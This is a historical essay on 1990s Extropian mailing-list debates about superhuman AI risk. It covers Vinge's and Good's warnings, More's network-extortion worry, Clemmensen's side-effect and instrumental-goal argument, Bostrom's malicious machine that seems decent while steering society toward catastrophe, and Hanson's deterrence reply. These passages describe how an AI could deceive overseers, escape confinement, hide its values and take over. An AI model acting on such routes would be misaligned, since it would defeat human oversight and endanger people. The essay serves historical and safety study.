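# How the Extropians Received Warnings about Dangerous Superhuman AI

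## The Extropians, their mailing list and what survives of it

The Extropians were a movement of technology enthusiasts that formed in southern California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. They wanted much longer lives and much greater intelligence, saw no natural limit to either, and expected science to provide both. Their email list, which opened in 1991, carried some of the earliest public arguments that an artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability might destroy humanity, along with other members' replies.

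Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* dates the first issue of *Extropy* magazine to August/September 1988, when More and his friend Tom Bell, who signed himself T. O. Morrow, put out fifty copies. The two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, according to James Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, and it held its first conference in 1994. The mailing list began after the magazine and before the Institute. More recalled in a post of 3 August 1996 that Perry Metzger started it and very soon turned it over to others. Hal Finney recalled in a post of 7 August 1996 that he joined in August 1991.

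The welcome message that David McFadzean, the list's manager, posted in October 1996 gives a fair idea of what members expected of technology. They looked forward to lifespans beyond the genetic limit, cryonic suspension (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), higher human intelligence, AI, nanotechnology and the settlement of space. Many called themselves libertarians. According to the message, arguing that death is desirable or that governments are good for people would waste everyone's time, but practical obstacles to Extropian hopes were worth discussing, the sooner the better. A warning about AI could plausibly count as discussion of such an obstacle.

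*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles. Under one of them, dynamic optimism, More advocated "a rational, action-based optimism, shunning both blind faith and stagnant pessimism". In the passage on technology, which bears more directly on AI, he favoured the "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and refused to "cringe before the unfamiliar". He expected people to evolve alongside their machines and eventually merge with them. If that was right, a superhuman AI need not be a rival, since its makers would be growing along with it. Much of the later argument was about whether they could grow fast enough.

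### The vocabulary

Much of the list members' private shorthand came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. They wrote "SI" for a *superintelligence*, a mind far more capable than any human, and ">AI" for an artificial one. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Speed alone may never produce the strong form; Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a speeded-up dog any human insight. Members called a superintelligence of godlike ability a *Power*, a word from Vinge's novels.

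*Self-improvement* meant an AI using its own intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The feedback is important because, if a smarter AI is also better at designing AI, each gain can bring the next one sooner.

*Singularity* had two easily confused senses. For Vinge it was the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the new minds would set the pace of progress. Without them, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches. More's *Principles* define it more loosely, as a time when everything is so different and changing so fast that nobody today can foresee what lies beyond it, and he attributes the expectation only to "some of us". A member could therefore look forward to More's Singularity without believing in superhuman AI.

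*Uploading* meant moving a human mind into a computer. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the roboticist Hans Moravec described one method, which he called downloading. As parts of an ageing brain fail, surgeons replace them with electronic equivalents that work at least as well. The person's thoughts continue throughout. Eventually nothing biological is left, and the personality is a pattern that can move between machines like any program. Some members planned to upload themselves. For *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story in the British newspaper the *Observer*, Jim McClellan sat in a Los Angeles flat with an Extropian who described the body he wanted after his upload. Uploading was also relevant to the danger from AI, because some members hoped to upload themselves before AI surpassed them.

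### Warnings already in print

The British statistician I. J. Good had described the danger by 1959, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reprinted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good reasoned that once a machine was good enough at design, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good explained why switching off the power might not work. A machine whose advice people trusted could recommend its own operators, choose ones with no reason to worry about their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

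Extropians were more likely to know Good's 1965 version, because Vinge quoted it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Human survival depends on that condition, and Vinge complained that Good had not followed it up. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

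Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that the "physical extinction of the human race is one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest one, given how people treat animals. He then considered ways of preventing it and found each inadequate.

- A ban would fail because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, so forbidding the work only ensures that someone else gets there first.
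- Confinement, which the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler thought workable, would fail too. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's own time, a way out would turn up.
- Rules built into the machine would make it less able if they were strict enough to work, and competition would then favour the machines without them.

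In Vinge's view, people still had some influence over the starting conditions. He had hoped that raising human intelligence through networks and interfaces would be clearly safer than building AI, but he ended up unsure, because humans evolved to see competition as deadly and a mind built from scratch might be gentler. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and treat unaltered people kindly.

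Vinge argued strongly that nobody could stop or confine a superhuman mind, but he gave little support for the claim that it would harm humans, relying mostly on the analogy with animals. Several later Extropian replies criticized this weakness.

Newcomers to the list could have found a third warning in the recommended reading. More's book list and McFadzean's welcome message both include Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which More had reviewed in the second issue of *Extropy* under his earlier name, Max T. O'Connor. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. He wanted to build them anyway, arguing that a culture that does not keep growing will sooner or later meet a virus or an asteroid that it cannot survive.

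### A private list and a partial archive

The list was private for its first five years. The *Extropians Digest*, which bundled recent messages into a single email, carried a standing notice (as in the issue of 17 July 1993) that nobody could forward a message without its author's permission. One purpose was to let people speak without their employers finding out. The policy changed in the summer of 1996. On 25 July, now that the list had a new server and a public archive, More reposted the *Principles* for newer subscribers.

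The old messages remained in members' private copies. Tim Freeman, in *History/archive of list* (1996), pointed out that anyone who published them would need permission from a great many people or be blamed by them, and concluded that anything of value in them was "essentially lost". But More wrote on 11 August 1996 that he had almost all the postings, mostly on floppy disks. Robin Hanson, in *Old Extropians Archives* (1996), had proposed that a volunteer collect everybody's copies and use a program to delete the words of anyone who had not consented. Two weeks later More was still asking who had volunteered. By June 1999 another member, Harvey Newstrom, believed that no archive of the early days existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying in *Re: Nextropians* (1999), compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

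A few digests from scattered days in the summer of 1993 are now online. The mail headers on some of them, including one of 9 August, show delivery to More's university address, so the digests probably come from his own files. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reports that all seventeen issues of the magazine survive as scans. It also describes a collection of list messages from 1996 to 2003 and an official archive of the successor list from October 2003 on.

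Many messages survive from mid-1996 onward. Boyd Kane, in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, counted about 130,000 from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, before he added the successor list. Wei Dai, a list member who put up a copy of the archive, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it. Muehlhauser had written in his timeline that everything before 1998 was private, and he conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. Anyone who starts reading in 1998 misses the earliest sustained arguments about dangerous AI.

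Calling a warning on the list "first" means only that it is the first in the surviving public record. Five years of argument came before that record properly starts, and the fragments from 1993 suggest that people were already actively discussing AI.

### Warnings from before August 1996

The earliest dated piece in the movement's own pages is Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which he wrote in 1992 and *Extropy* printed in March 1993. He imagined AIs and uploaded humans in a vast computer network, earning memory and computing time in something like a free market. Those that earn too little shrink and vanish, or merge with others. Humans start at a disadvantage because a human mind needs a simulated body to stay sane, which Moravec compared to plodding along in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, people would swap parts of their minds for programs bought from the AIs,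 until what remained "could in no sense be considered any longer human". The AIs outcompete humans without attacking them, and Moravec did not suggest trying to avoid this outcome.

Reboil's index of *Extropy* covers issues 2 to 17. Four of the titles mention uploads or uploading, and none refers to danger from AI. The magazine could still have printed a plainer warning, since titles are weak evidence of what an article contains.

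Hanson raised the subject on the list on 16 July 1993, in a message headed "What are big upcoming problems?" He argued that cautious people should look at the downside of a technology first, because a few big losses can outweigh many gains. He listed some twenty candidate problems and put "Insolent AI" third, without explaining the phrase, after runaway nanotechnology ("grey goo") and sudden shifts of power caused by a nanotechnology breakthrough. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, answered the same day with a different worry, that robots would replace something like 90% of the workforce, though he expected the long run to be "rather pleasant".

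A fuller exchange followed nine days later over Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993), a book chapter he had shared with the list. It describes a peaceful Earth, where laws built into robot companies protect the human population, and a lawless space beyond, where superintelligences "too dangerous for Earth" live. In space, a mind that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten by another, which uses its matter and useful thoughts for its own purposes. In his review of 25 July 1993, Hanson questioned this division. He asked why people with the power to enforce protective laws on Earth would not enforce them throughout the solar system, and what would save the slow-growing society on Earth if competition doomed such societies in space.

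Moravec largely conceded. In a reply of 26 July 1993 he wrote that in the "easiest future" the robots take over as soon as they can "and biology is a dead duck", and that his own scenario merely "holds the fort a little longer". He also posted part of the next chapter, in which superintelligent minds spread outward from the solar system, converting all the matter they meet into computing machinery, and Earth's robot defenders are helpless against them. This is close to what this report calls the side-effect argument, that a superintelligence could destroy humanity without malice while pursuing some other goal. But Moravec did not much mind the end of biological humanity that he was forecasting. He thought the expanding minds would record whatever they consumed and might run it again as a simulation, with its inhabitants "more secure in their existence" than before.

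Steve Witham's post sounded more like a warning. In a thread called "Enslaved AIs", also on 26 July, he expected people to have little time between the first human-level AI and AIs' dominance of the economy, because the necessary hardware would probably already be widespread when the software arrived. He wrote that "it's all over" once a copy gets onto a public file server.

There must have been much more of this, because two days earlier Paul Whitmore had complained of a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in many of the postings about future competition with robots. Most of the postings that annoyed him are missing. Whitmore thought the worry was misplaced because the interesting problems in science and economics were nowhere near exhausted, and people could always earn a living as sophisticated choosers of goods. Dave Krieger, who quoted the complaint on 26 July, counted himself an AI sceptic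 and did not expect intelligent machines until computers were as complex as the human brain.

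## The first surviving warnings, August to November 1996

About a month after the list's public archive began, its members started a ten-day argument over whether superhuman AI would leave any room for people. Max More, Dan Clemmensen and Nicholas Bostrom each gave a warning in the thread, which was titled "Thinking about the future...". The earliest trace of the thread is a message David Musick sent on 25 August. Musick gave a fourth warning in November, when he was much less relaxed about the prospect than he had been in August.

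### The thread, day by day

In *Controlling AI* (1996), Peter Voss quoted the main part of Musick's August message. Musick expected technology to produce forms of life far more capable than people, did not think people could control them for long, and doubted that existing life would stand much of a chance. "I sort of think it's a good thing," he wrote, since people approve of the survival of the fittest as long as they are the fittest. Voss replied "I'll die trying!" and said that he valued AI only so far as it expanded his own life and the lives of people dear to him.

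The argument then went as follows.

- 26 August: Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member, wrote that humanity's successors would probably not outcompete it, because they would live somewhere else. More gave his warning in reply. Within two hours Hanson answered that More put too much weight on values and too little on social institutions.
- 27 August: Bostrom asked Hanson to explain, and Hanson said that legal and military deterrence works on agents with all sorts of values. An unsigned message, *controlling AI* (1996), proposed building AIs that love humans.
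- 29 August: A member asked what an AI would need, and what it could possibly want to destroy people for. The archived copy has lost the sender's name. Nadia Reed Raven St Crow probably wrote it, since St Crow's message of 4 September mentions having asked about an AI's needs before.
- 30 August: Bostrom and Hanson settled what Hanson's position was, namely that people would hunt down an AI that harmed them. That evening Clemmensen answered the question of the 29th with the side-effect argument.
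- 31 August: Clemmensen extended the argument in a branch of the thread with the title "The SI That Ate Chicago".
- 3 September: Bostrom gave his warning about a single malicious AI. Hanson, Clemmensen and Eric Watt Forste all replied the same day.
- 4 September: Bostrom listed three things that might turn an AI bad, and Clemmensen restated his own case twice, once at length and once in a few lines.

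Hardly anybody in these messages doubted that superhuman AI was possible. People disagreed about how it would behave and whether anyone could influence that.

### Max More and extortion through the networks

Sandberg had supported his claim about separate homes with an example. Small, dry machines would find Earth unpleasant, with its oxidizing air and deep gravity well, and could get materials more easily in the asteroid belt. Humans do badly in space. The two might therefore settle in different places and trade. More thought this a good point but saw a gap in it, which was the time before anyone moved out. His reasoning ran roughly like this:

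1. SI will quite possibly, even probably, arrive before really good robots do.
2. Early SIs would therefore not move around much physically. They would exist in distributed form in computer networks.
3. People use the same networks for functions that are crucial to them.
4. SIs with no regard for human interests could therefore exert "massive extortionary power", if they were inclined to.
5. So the people who build SIs should pay attention to the values and motivations they put in.

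But More also thought that an SI without robots would need people to do physical things for it, which would leave people in a strong position. He described a standoff in which each side has power over the other, and he did not say which would prevail. His warning is the mildest of the four because this standoff does not imply human extinction. It also assumes the least, since it requires only an SI that can damage systems people rely on, without nanotechnology or runaway self-improvement.

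More used stronger language in another message, sent four seconds earlier. He promised to encourage AI researchers to build in values that would make an SI less likely to destroy humans or disregard their interests. He would much rather support systems that add directly to human intelligence, "so we don't get left behind". He suspected that most research would go into specialized systems, for jobs such as air traffic control, drug design and finding new theorems, because that was where the money was. This did not completely reassure him, because once the components existed, he wrote, someone would want to put them together just to show it could be done. He also recommended Peter James's novel *Host*, partly in the hope that it would make the "AI-at-any-cost folks" on the list think again.

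The last step is weak because it assumes that builders can choose an SI's values and that those values will not change. Earlier the same day, Sandberg had written that an AI flexible enough to be interesting would probably change whatever goals its makers gave it. On the 27th he agreed with More that values were important but warned that they might be hard to code. More did not answer this in the thread. Sandberg also doubted the extortion, because any SI could work out that people respond to it irrationally. An extortionist cannot count on such victims to give in. That might deter an SI from making threats, but one that had no use for human cooperation could still do the damage.

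### Dan Clemmensen and the side-effect argument

The question of 29 August was fair, because hunger, fear and rivalry make animals dangerous to each other, and a computer need not have any of them. In reply, Clemmensen argued in several steps that an SI might have no reason to take people into account, even if it did not want to destroy humanity.

He considered only SIs motivated to become more intelligent. Many other kinds might be possible, but in his view only this kind mattered, because it alone has a built-in feedback loop. He thought the first SI would very likely be of this kind, because its creators would probably have the same motivation and would otherwise have little reason to build one. He expected the first SI to begin as a person and a computer working together, so it might well include its creator.

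He agreed with More that such an SI would need people, but only at first. It would use them as people use each other, by contracting for services in writing or over the telephone, and an SI on the internet could easily get credit card numbers and bank accounts. With hired help, it could have whatever automated tools it wanted within days or weeks. After that, usefulness would no longer be a reason to keep humanity around.

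In the last step, Clemmensen supposed that the SI might decide to increase its computing speed by converting all the mass in the solar system, most of which is in the Sun, into computing units. Clemmensen wrote that this is "likely to be unhealthy for the humans". The SI might then compress everything into a neutron star, and people would die as a "trivial side effect" of the construction.

Clemmensen (1996) had already used the neutron star in *Paths to the Singularity*, an essay he last updated on 20 April. He reasoned that signals take time to cross a computer, so a denser computer is faster. He estimated that a computer with the Sun's mass would run a million to a billion times faster if it were made of neutron matter instead of ordinary atoms. (Clemmensen said in January 2002 that he had lost the essay, but the writer Damien Broderick had kept a copy.) The side-effect argument doesn't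 require that computing with neutrons be possible, only that an SI would prefer some other use of matter to the present one.

A bigger problem was the SI's motivation. If the danger came only from machines that want intelligence for its own sake, people could try not to build them. In a reply to Forste on 31 August, Clemmensen extended the argument to other machines. In what is probably the most important sentence in the thread, he pointed out that most goals are easier to reach for a more intelligent SI, so it will probably pursue more intelligence as an intermediate goal, whatever its final goal. An SI with a harmless-sounding purpose could therefore still end up wanting all the computing matter it can get.

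By 3 September Clemmensen had reduced this to a rule that an AI is likely to destroy humanity as a side effect unless it has "the active preservation of humanity" as a goal. On this view, it is not enough for an AI to lack hostility. He added that the same argument applies to any SI that can rapidly increase its own intelligence, including a computer-enhanced human.

He also described how the takeover might go, imagining himself as part of the first SI. He would enlarge the computer part of himself and use the extra intelligence to get control of a lot of money and solve the remaining engineering problems of nanotechnology. Then he would send purchase orders to machine-tool makers, hire people, and build the first assemblers, which are devices that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Within weeks the SI would have more intelligence, sensors and working limbs than all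 of humanity. It would still lack some human knowledge, but it could work out most of that from first principles and get much of the rest by uploading volunteers.

He hoped to save the people who wanted saving. If the SI inherited his morality, it would try to preserve them, but he admitted that he could not justify this on utilitarian grounds. He could only hope that a superior intelligence would discover some compelling reason to be nice.

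Clemmensen's logic holds up better than his numbers. He expected an SI within a decade, but none had appeared by 2006. His estimate of weeks seems to come from the April essay, where he guessed that a planner with only human-level ability would need between a few days and three weeks to buy companies and order the machinery. He didn't explain how he arrived at that range.

An SI could also want more intelligence without wanting as much as possible. Many goals are easier to reach with extra computing power, but a goal that is nearly complete, or that requires leaving things alone, gives no reason to take the Sun apart. Clemmensen's shortest version, on 4 September, assumes an SI that judges that a maximal increase in computing capacity would best serve its goals. He said he could think of many such goals but didn't list them. On 22 September he was still defending the neutron star against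 Hanson, who asked why all SIs would come to care so little about the distant future, when sending mass out of the solar system might bring much larger returns. Clemmensen answered that an SI would think so fast that any such return would seem hopelessly far away.

Despite its gaps, the argument persuaded at least one sceptic. St Crow could not see why an AI would be malicious, and wondered whether an error-correcting mind would spot and remove such a flaw early. But St Crow could "easily see" the side-effect scenario, and compared it to people paving over a forest to build a city.

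### Nicholas Bostrom and the single malicious AI

Bostrom, who wrote from the London School of Economics, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought the risk from AI to a wide readership. He joined this thread by asking Hanson questions. Hanson had claimed that the police would deal with a dangerous AI, and Bostrom tested that claim by assuming the worst about the machine's intentions.

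Bostrom granted that Hanson was right about a moderate AI, "a very brilliant human and then some". If it misbehaved in a laboratory, someone would switch it off. If it was running a banking system, the economic losses could be large, but it could hardly destroy everyone unless people gave it control of something like the US nuclear arsenal. However, people on the list were discussing a machine a million times faster than a human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. Vinge had used the same ratio to argue that such a mind would escape any confinement, and Bostrom used it to argue that the machine might not have to break any rules that anyone could see.

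Bostrom argued that society is partly chaotic, so a small push can have large consequences later, but also regular enough that some of those consequences are predictable. A machine that knew much more sociology and psychology than people do would see connections that look to them like irrelevant coincidence. It could make suggestions that each seemed very reasonable but together shifted attitudes and policies, while appearing throughout to be "a perfectly decent machine". How much it would have to shift them depends on how far society already is from "the nearest road to disaster", which Bostrom thought might be close. He mentioned a deadly virus that comes out of a medical experiment by accident, and a small incident that sets off escalating hatred between China and the United States.

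He concluded that if the world contained only one full-blown AI, and it was malicious, the odds were that it could annihilate humanity within decades. He was not predicting that this would happen, but he thought the conclusion held even for a society determined from the start to take the necessary precautions.

The two premises about society are in tension. The more chaotic society is, the smaller the push needed to cause a catastrophe, but the harder the push is to aim. Bostrom noticed this, or something close to it, since he wrote that the AI's power would depend on how much sociology and psychology there was left to discover. Nobody knew in 1996 how much that was, and a clever machine might find little. But an AI whose goal was to cause a disaster of any kind would not have to aim very well.

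Hanson conceded the danger of one mean AI far ahead of everybody else but denied that this was realistic, since AIs would be roughly level and could police each other. On 4 September Bostrom gave two answers. In the first, a fast scenario that he credited to Clemmensen, a self-improving AI needs only access to a nanotechnology laboratory to leave everyone else behind, and the contest would be over before anyone else knew about it. The second answer allowed for slow progress. The first AI's discoveries would spread, and people would use them to build other AIs. But those AIs would in effect be its offspring and might inherit its values, especially if it had quietly influenced how computers developed. The AIs could then tacitly agree to get rid of "the human pest".

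Then he asked what would make the original AI bad, and gave three possible causes:

1. Accident, by which he meant misprogramming.
2. A bad group of humans, who build it for military or commercial purposes. To be first they would presumably have to be powerful already, success would make them more so, and their values would therefore probably go into later AIs as well.
3. Moral convergence. Sufficiently intelligent beings might come to value the same things, perhaps because values are in some sense objective, and what they all come to see might be that annihilating humans is for the best.

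He noted that in the second and third cases, policing would fail even if progress was slow and the first AI had little influence on the others. The AIs meant to do the policing would have the same values as the criminal, in one case because the same people built them and in the other because every capable enough mind arrives at those values. Hanson's scheme has much hope only in the case of an accident, since a programming error in one machine need not occur in machines that somebody else designed.

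The third cause is unusual. Others on the list offered the idea that intelligence leads to shared values as reassurance, but Bostrom saw that it could just as well be a reason for worry. He added in brackets, "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?" It is hard to tell how seriously he meant that.

Clemmensen's danger doesn't clearly fit Bostrom's list, because Bostrom was asking how an AI might become bad, and a superintelligence that takes the Sun apart to use its matter for computing is not bad in his sense. The danger could be classed as an accident, in which the programmers forgot to make the AI care about people, but a reader who thought only of bugs and villains would miss it.

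### David Musick and the wastefulness of humans

Musick (1996) opened a different thread, *Transforming Ourselves*, on 16 November by asking how people could avoid being destroyed by their own creations. He thought people could control the machines for a while, until the machines became too clever. He saw only one real solution, which was for people to build powerful machines into their own bodies and minds and to start training those minds at once. "The universe is a huge tournament," he wrote, and contestants who are not good enough are eliminated.

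Burkhead (1996), replying under the same title, objected to the word "destroyed". He wrote that the computer company Sun Microsystems was far more intelligent and powerful than he was, yet he did not consider it a threat to his existence, and he asked why a clever machine should be different.

Musick answered on 17 November. The message did not seem to be getting through, so he sent it again the next day, and the archive has both copies. He agreed with Burkhead about the short term. Machines would be a great benefit, and even ones several times more intelligent than people would probably have no reason to hurt anyone. The trouble would come later, and he argued for it as follows:

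1. Once machines can guide their own development they will improve very quickly, and there is no realistic way to prevent this.
2. They will eventually be far beyond anything like present humanity.
3. Minds of that sort will want to get as much intelligence as possible out of the matter and energy available.
4. Humans use a great deal of matter and energy for the small amount of thinking they do.
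5. The machines will therefore take humans apart and put the material to better use.

Musick expected this to trouble the machines about as much as soil bacteria trouble someone building a house. They would even think it a good deed, because to them an ordinary person would look more destructive than a mass murderer looks to us. The Sun wastes far more than people do, so they would probably also want to strip off its matter until fusion stopped, then burn the fuel in controlled reactions. Musick said he did not know whether a Sun that lost so much mass would cool down or explode. It would cool, because fusion depends on the pressure of the layers above. In the meantime, the machines might surround the Sun with orbiting collectors built from the planets.

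The argument depends on its third step, which Musick took from the movement's own creed. "Extropy" was the Extropians' word for the opposite of entropy, the growth of order and intelligence, which they wanted to increase. Musick called his machines "hard-core Extropians" who would be constantly working to reduce entropy, and remarked that this was simply the most intelligent and self-serving approach. People would die because the machines took the list's own ideal completely seriously and had no special fondness for humans. This is not convincing as an account of machines in general, because an intelligent mind need not hate waste. A member who signed as Max M, who was not More, complained that Musick treated all the machines as a single character, when machines in different parts of the solar system would develop different aims. The argument is much better if Clemmensen's point about intermediate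 goals replaces the creed, because machines with very different goals may all have a use for the same matter.

Musick predicted that people who did not transform themselves would survive for one or two hundred years, possibly less. He was optimistic that those committed to transforming themselves could keep up. He apologized for sounding like a doomsayer and ended with a request: "Someone please convince me that my reasoning is incorrect." He added that he did not necessarily want humans to be wiped out, but was not sure that it could be avoided for as long as most people would find comfortable.

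Musick changed his mind in less than a week. On 19 November he described the end of present-day humanity as a transformation, and asked whether the butterfly destroys the caterpillar. By the 22nd, after Forste suggested that advanced beings might use people to process certain kinds of information, Musick had concluded that extremely powerful beings were unlikely to be a threat. Within three months he had welcomed humanity's replacement, then dreaded it, then stopped expecting it. His warning is good evidence that members of the list could construct such an argument, but much weaker evidence of a settled fear.

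### Where the four warnings differ

| | Why the AI does harm | How many AIs | How long it takes | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | No regard for human interests, and a willingness to extort | Several, in shared networks | A period before good robotics; no dates | Builders attend to its values; people augment themselves |
| Clemmensen | Indifference | One that matters | Weeks, once an SI exists | Hope that it develops a morality that preserves people |
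| Bostrom | Malice, from one of three causes | One, or one and its offspring | Decades; much less with a breakthrough | None in these messages |
| Musick | Indifference, and disapproval of waste | Many, with the same outlook | A century or two | People transform themselves fast enough to keep up |

Bostrom's scenario takes decades and Clemmensen's takes weeks, mostly because the AIs use different methods. Bostrom's malicious AI works through human society by persuasion, so it has to wait for elections, laboratories and governments. Clemmensen's AI buys machine tools and stops depending on people, so its timetable is set by how fast its own factories work. Over decades, people would have time to build other AIs and notice a pattern, but in weeks they would have almost no time to do so.

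Malice was a useful assumption for Bostrom because Hanson had claimed that deterrence works across a wide range of values, and the natural way to test that claim is with the worst values. But the assumption promptly led St Crow and Forste to ask why an AI would be malicious in the first place. Clemmensen's version doesn't raise that question because it doesn't assume malice.

The proposed remedies were thin. More was the only one of the four to name a group of people with a job to do before an SI existed. Clemmensen said on 3 September that he was still trying to figure out how transhumanists could help an SI acquire a morality that protects people, a change from April, when his essay had called any attempt to design a "good" one futile. Musick, like More in his second remedy, proposed that people improve themselves about as fast as machines do. But he also said that the machines would develop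 faster than anything ever has on this planet, and he did not explain how anyone limited by a human brain could keep up.

### What later arguments kept and dropped

The later case for worrying about AI reuses much of this, most clearly Clemmensen's intermediate goal. In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. By then writers had extended it from intelligence to resources and self-preservation. Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips has the same structure as Clemmensen's solar system example. Paperclips make it plainer that the final goal can be as trivial as you like, whereas an SI that wants to be more intelligent sounds ambitious and a little sinister.

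Bostrom's idea of a machine that seems perfectly decent while it steers society towards disaster also appears in later arguments. Econlib (2016) published a numbered statement of the AI-risk argument with a critic's responses. One point was that AIs might hide their real thoughts from their programmers and give no sign of having different values until they were nearly certain of winning. The critic agreed. The next point was that AIs might gain in capability very rapidly and end up far ahead, a step that Clemmensen and Bostrom had relied on in September 1996 and that people already disputed then. The critic disagreed with this point, at least in spirit, on the grounds that Hanson had won his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the subject.

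Later arguments seldom begin with a malicious AI. Of Bostrom's three causes, misprogramming has become the main concern, now understood as a machine pursuing what its makers specified rather than what they meant. The danger from a bad group of humans is now treated separately, as misuse. Moral convergence has mostly disappeared, and Bostrom himself later argued for nearly the opposite, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Musick's judgement on waste has disappeared too, but later arguments still include the idea behind it, that people consist of matter a machine could use for something else.

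Two of the lost assumptions had offered hope. Clemmensen expected the first SI to include a human being, whose morality might carry over into it, but most later versions of the argument start from a machine that doesn't include a human. Max More expected a period when SIs would need people to do physical work for them. An AI that can order its own factory within weeks skips that period, so his standoff had little relevance to arguments that assume a fast takeoff.

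The 1996 warnings contain little explanation of why it would be difficult to give a machine good values. More told builders to pay attention to the matter, as if attention might be enough. Sandberg remarked, in part of one sentence, that values might be hard to code. Nobody followed this up in the surviving messages of the thread, though much of the later literature is about that difficulty.

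## The reply that law, trade and rival AIs would restrain it

Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology and later an economist at George Mason University, thought More was worrying too much about an AI's values. He began his answer to the warnings by asking what stops people from killing each other now. He made his argument in four short messages between 26 August and 3 September 1996, and he has defended versions of it ever since.

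### Hanson's four messages

Hanson began by noting that the United States is not usually at war with Mexico and that tall people have not slaughtered short people. He thought this had little to do with how much each American values Mexican lives or whether tall people like short people. He credited the peace to armies that deter other nations, laws that deter crime within a nation, and the various ways in which people need each other.

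Hanson saw little to fear from AIs "who are not enslaved", who own property and have alliances with different nations and corporations. The word "different" is probably important, because AIs with ties to competing human groups have less reason to unite against all humans. He did leave his readers one thing to fear, an AI that could do their jobs better and for less money.

Max More wanted builders to control what an AI wants, while Hanson wanted the AI to have a place in society, which implies giving it more freedom. Hanson didn't explain why enslaved AIs would be dangerous, but the obvious reason is that a slave has no property to lose and no contracts worth protecting.

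The next day Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that society largely determines people's values. Hanson said no, he meant deterrence, which works whatever people's values are. This is a better argument, because society might not shape the values of an AI built in a laboratory, while deterrence only requires that the AI want something punishment can take away.

On 30 August Hanson added that if hunting down a violent AI was not enough of a deterrent, people might kill "all its kin" too. This would work only if people noticed the crime, traced it to the right machine and reached every copy. Threatening the kin gives related AIs a reason to watch each other beforehand, but once one of them has attacked, the innocent ones may as well join in, since people will try to kill them anyway.

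In reply to Bostrom's scenario of a malicious and vastly faster machine, Hanson conceded that if the rest of the world was far behind, "we would be at its mercy". He added that people similarly fear one person controlling any vastly superior technology, such as nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or homemade black holes. He still expected AIs to stay evenly matched enough to police each other. He gave no reason for this expectation, even though human police would have little chance against such a machine without help from other AIs.

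Anders Sandberg provided some support in a passage that Clemmensen quoted on 10 September. Sandberg complained that people kept imagining a workstation at MIT transcending overnight. He wrote that subhuman AIs would come before human-level ones, and human-level ones before SIs, and that people would learn about the dangers along the way. If so, an SI is less likely to take everyone by surprise. But rival AIs might still not be equally capable, because one project could go through the same steps sooner than the rest.

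### What a superintelligence might need people for

Hanson had said that people need each other, but he hadn't said what an SI would need from people. Eric Watt Forste suggested an answer. In his first attempt, which Clemmensen quoted on 31 August, he pointed out that most people look something up on the Web before trying to work it out from scratch. He argued that an SI would likewise solve more problems by cooperating with human researchers than by eating them. Clemmensen agreed, but only for the early stages. He thought the SI could soon work things out faster than it could ask, and that once enough people had uploaded, the knowledge left in "meat" humans would no longer be very attractive.

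On 3 September Forste made a better argument, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek held that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, such as which machine is idle this week or what a customer would accept as a substitute. No central planner can collect it all, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. A market can still use it, through prices. When someone who knows about a shortage offers to pay more, the price rises, and people who have never heard of the shortage use less.

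Forste recommended *The Constitution of Liberty* and *Law, Legislation, and Liberty*, which he read as books about computation as well as politics. He applied them to an SI as follows:

1. An SI as such can only compute. If that was all it wanted to do, it would threaten nobody.
2. To do anything else, it needs a vast network of sensors and moving parts.
3. Five billion humans, each with senses, hands and a brain as good as a supercomputer, already form such a network. Building another would waste time and resources.
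4. Humans also hold the local information about resources that the SI might want to use.
5. The only useful ways to get at all of that information are the price system and, possibly, "uplifting" everybody, which means raising them to much greater intelligence.

An SI should therefore prefer cooperation. Forste hoped it would uplift people who consented and trade with the rest. He admitted that an SI might see a flaw in Hayek that he couldn't, and suggested that anyone seriously worried should look for such flaws before building an SI.

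Clemmensen's SI is a problem for the first step, because its only goal is to compute as much as possible, and it takes the solar system apart to do so. Clemmensen also attacked the third step, arguing that hiring people requires contracts and management, and that an SI with nanotechnology, or even ordinary general-purpose robots, would soon do better without that overhead.

He was more convincing about the hands than about the knowledge. An SI could perhaps work out physics from first principles, but not which warehouse has spare copper wire. For such facts it would have to rely on its own sensors and on the people who had agreed to upload. Forste's argument has another gap, though, which Clemmensen didn't mention. Much local knowledge is valuable only because humans are the customers, and an SI building things for itself doesn't need to know what sells in a particular town. Hayek gives good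 reasons for many separate SIs to use prices when trading with each other, but not for them to trade with humans.

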